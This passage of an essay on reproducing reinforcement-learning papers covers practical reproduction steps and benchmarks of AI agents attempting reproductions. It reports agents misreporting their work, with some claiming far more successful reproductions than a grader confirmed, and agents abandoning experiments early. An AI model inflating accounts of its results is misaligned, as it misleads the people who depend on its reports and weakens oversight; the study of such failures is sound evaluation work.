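2. Run the original code before writing your own, and allow a few days at most to get it working. This can save you from spending months trying to match a score that the authors' own program doesn't reach. Save its measurements for later. You don't have to read the code to run it, so your own version can still be independent.
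3. Train a known algorithm, such as a library's PPO, in the paper's environment with the true reward. A familiar algorithm with a known score can expose a problem like the missing fish in Seaquest before you blame the new method.
4. Try your own code on small diagnostic tasks, such as DERAIL's, where a low score has fewer possible causes than on Atari. Include a run with a constant reward, in case the agent can succeed without learning the reward at all.
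5. Compare learning curves and internal measurements with the saved ones or a shared log, starting with the first few updates. Final scores hide many silent faults, and step-by-step records can catch some that the curves miss.
6. Only then pay for more seeds. If you find a bug afterwards, you have to pay for every run again.

The second step isn't always affordable. The machine needed for OpenAI's 2019 language-model code cost nearly $3,000 per run. A small project would do better to skip that run and compare its program with somebody else's saved measurements.

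### Can an AI agent write the code?

*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, was an early test of whether AI agents can reproduce research papers. The agent receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and has to write the code from scratch, without the authors' code. A language model grades the result against a detailed list of requirements that the paper's authors helped write. Four of the 20 papers involve RL.

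In the first tests, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned an average of 21% of the available credit. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27%.

Many later scores are much higher, but they often come from an easier version called Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. The o1 model scored 43% on Code-Dev and 24% on the full benchmark. By late 2025, the developers of the DeepCode agent had reported about 74% on Code-Dev. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) also uses Code-Dev, on a smaller set of papers that includes RL, and limits each agent to one hour because the original agents had improved little after that. None of these scores shows how well the newest models would do on the full benchmark.

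A grade based only on reading the code is weak evidence of whether an RL program works. A careful grader would have marked down Rahtz's working program for its dropout mistake and approved the corrected version, which didn't train.

*AutoReproduce* (2025) describes an AI agent that looks for details missing from a paper in the work it cites and the code released with that work. The developers call this tracing a "paper lineage". The agent then writes and tests its own program. This approach should suit RL, where programs often inherit details from older ones, such as the automatic press of the fire button in PPO's Atari code. The system outperformed earlier ones on 13 papers from different areas of AI. But it can't recover a choice that appears only in unreleased code, and it may copy an old mistake along with the useful details.

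### A hundred papers as their authors left them

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, using whatever the authors had released. Earlier benchmarks usually withheld all the code or included only papers whose code already worked. The paper reports that recent models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning code from papers already known to be reproducible.

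For each paper, they chose one result that supported its main claim and the experiment that needed the least computing to test it. They also fixed a margin for success and a computing limit of up to 96 hours on an H100, a fast GPU. Four AI agents tried each paper once. A separate language model graded the logs and output files and treated each agent's report as unproven.

| What the authors released | What the AI agent had to do | Reproduced by the best agent | Average of the four agents |
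| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, data and trained model | Run or test it | 41% | 23% |
| Code and data | Train the model | 27% | 22% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% | 10% |

The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers in the first group and 4 of 33 in the last, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller differences in the table could be, because each agent attempted each paper only once.

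These success rates are not specific to RL. Salunkhe and colleagues don't count papers by field, but at least six of the 100 involve RL or RLHF, judging by their identifiers and target scores. Three of the six are in the first group, where an AI agent can succeed by testing a model that the authors have already trained. One of these three, a paper on RL with a single training example, has a target score of 73.6% on MATH-500 and an estimated computing time of about ten minutes. Matching that score would confirm that the released model performs as reported, but not that RL on one example produced that performance.

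The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against a number in the paper. Of those 63 attempts, 38 were on papers without code. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. In a further 76, it ran the experiment faithfully but missed the target, and without human attempts for comparison, nobody can tell whether the agent, the seed or the paper caused the miss.

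Agents ran the authors' own main script in 58 of 73 successful attempts, compared with 160 of the 299 failures whose cause the team classified. When successful agents had to rebuild a part, they checked it against a published number before using much computing time. This fits the advice to start with existing code and small checks, although papers that come with a working script are also easier to reproduce anyway.

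The AI agents also gave up early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance. On the 12 papers with the largest allowance, the four agents made 48 attempts, used about 6% of the time available and succeeded once, so more computing time alone would not have helped much.

The attempts were surprisingly cheap, at an average of $12.21 each. Including failed attempts, each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Rahtz's $850 would pay for about 70 attempts. If attempts cost the same in every group, a successful reproduction without the authors' code would cost about $124.

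The rates probably understate what the best AI systems of 2026 can do, because the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Wang and colleagues tested several of those models and reported 76% success with the original code. But they scored only results that five people had already reproduced, and they allowed eight H100s for up to 24 hours per paper. About 39% of those results required only evaluation, not training. The two studies don't conflict, because AI agents do well when a working way to reproduce a result already exists and much worse when they have to find one.

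### Good engineering, poor research

Testing whether a claim holds under a changed setup requires more than matching a number, because someone has to decide what evidence would settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, neither of them about RL. One question was how to describe and control a language model's persona, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data behind a model for tables.

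Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model and a separate budget for GPUs. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as conference reviewers would. They weren't neutral, because they knew an AI had written the paper and they had their own preferred answer, but they also knew the question better than most reviewers.

The AI agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People still had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

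The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Automated reviews had pointed out many of the same flaws as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all the same problems.

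Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI agents would fail, and newer models may do better. But the behaviour is especially worrying for reproduction, because an agent that runs a few weak experiments and confidently reports a negative result will produce misleading failed reproductions. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results.

### What agents save, and what is left

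The strongest evidence that AI agents remove labour comes from installing software and resolving conflicts, which used to take people hours. These problems were the main failure in only 24 of the 400 attempts in Salunkhe and colleagues' study, and one of the weaker agents accounted for 11 of those. When a package didn't support the machine's processor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash once rebuilt it from source. The papers being reproduced were recent, so a 2018 program would be a harder test, but this kind of work is what makes old code laborious to revive.

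Computing then makes up most of the cost. Each attempt with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about 15 cents for language-model output and $13.50 for GPU time. The 96-hour limit also excludes many important RL experiments. Each run of the corrected RLHF experiment on stories took nearly 580 hours on A100s, roughly twice the limit after allowing for the H100's greater speed. An AI agent can write the code for 17 seeds as quickly as for one, but each seed still takes as long to train.

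Missing details also remain a problem, as the drop from 41% to 15% suggests. AI agents can fill in some of them from memory, but then a successful reimplementation doesn't show that the paper describes the method adequately. For example, OpenAI's PPO code has been public for years and is probably in every current model's training data, so an agent asked to implement PPO "from the paper" may add details the paper doesn't report. A successful reimplementation by a person who had never seen the code would be better evidence.

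Judging whether a reproduction succeeded may be the hardest part to automate. When a paper gave no margin, Salunkhe and colleagues usually required a result within 5% of the published one. Suppose an RL method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10% of the average, and the published score equals the true average. A single run of a perfect copy would be within 5% of the published score only 38% of the time, and an average of five seeds about 74% of the time.

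Wang and colleagues used a margin that depends on how much five reference runs vary and comes to about three standard deviations. In the same example, that margin is 30%, so a program whose true average is 15% too low would pass more than nine times out of ten. Neither rule is wrong, but the same program may pass under one and fail under the other.

The AI agents' own verdicts can't replace the grader's. In the 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader counted 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 when the grader counted ten, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when the grader counted 27. The grader agreed fairly well with human graders, but only one person graded each attempt, so it's unclear how often people would agree with each other.

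This problem remains even when completion is checked carefully. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes 12 runs on four papers in which AI agents had to provide recorded evidence for each target. The agents matched all 158 targets, but in repeated runs they divided the same paper into different targets, and some runs' numbers were closer to the paper's than others.

In a 19-day event in 2026, 1,221 people used AI agents to test claims from papers accepted at ICML. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the participants covered 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The 12% is a poor estimate of how many papers are right, because an automated judge assessed the evidence and many tests were small or lacked necessary files. The event does show that people with AI agents can now attempt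 reproductions faster than anyone can check them.

If an AI agent fails to reproduce a paper's result, that should change your opinion of the paper very little. Suppose you are 80% confident in a claim, and an agent working without the paper's code reproduces a true result 15% of the time and appears to reproduce a false one 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failed attempt lowers your confidence only to 78%.

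There doesn't seem to be a detailed public account from 2026 of an AI agent reimplementing an RL paper, with the hours, cost and result, to compare with Rahtz's. The closest is Wang and colleagues' test on the offline RL method SCIQL, but its AI agents started from the authors' code. Salunkhe and colleagues have published their run logs, which should include up to 24 attempts on the six RL papers. Reading them would be an easy way to find out whether AI agents make the same mistakes as people.

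For now, a small project can reasonably let an AI agent install old software, write tests and run the diagnostic tasks. The project should set the target, the margin and the number of seeds before the agent starts, and ask for raw logs as well as a conclusion. A person still has to check what the trained policy does, because an agent that checks only the return can fail to notice that a simulated swimmer is scoring 130 by flailing.
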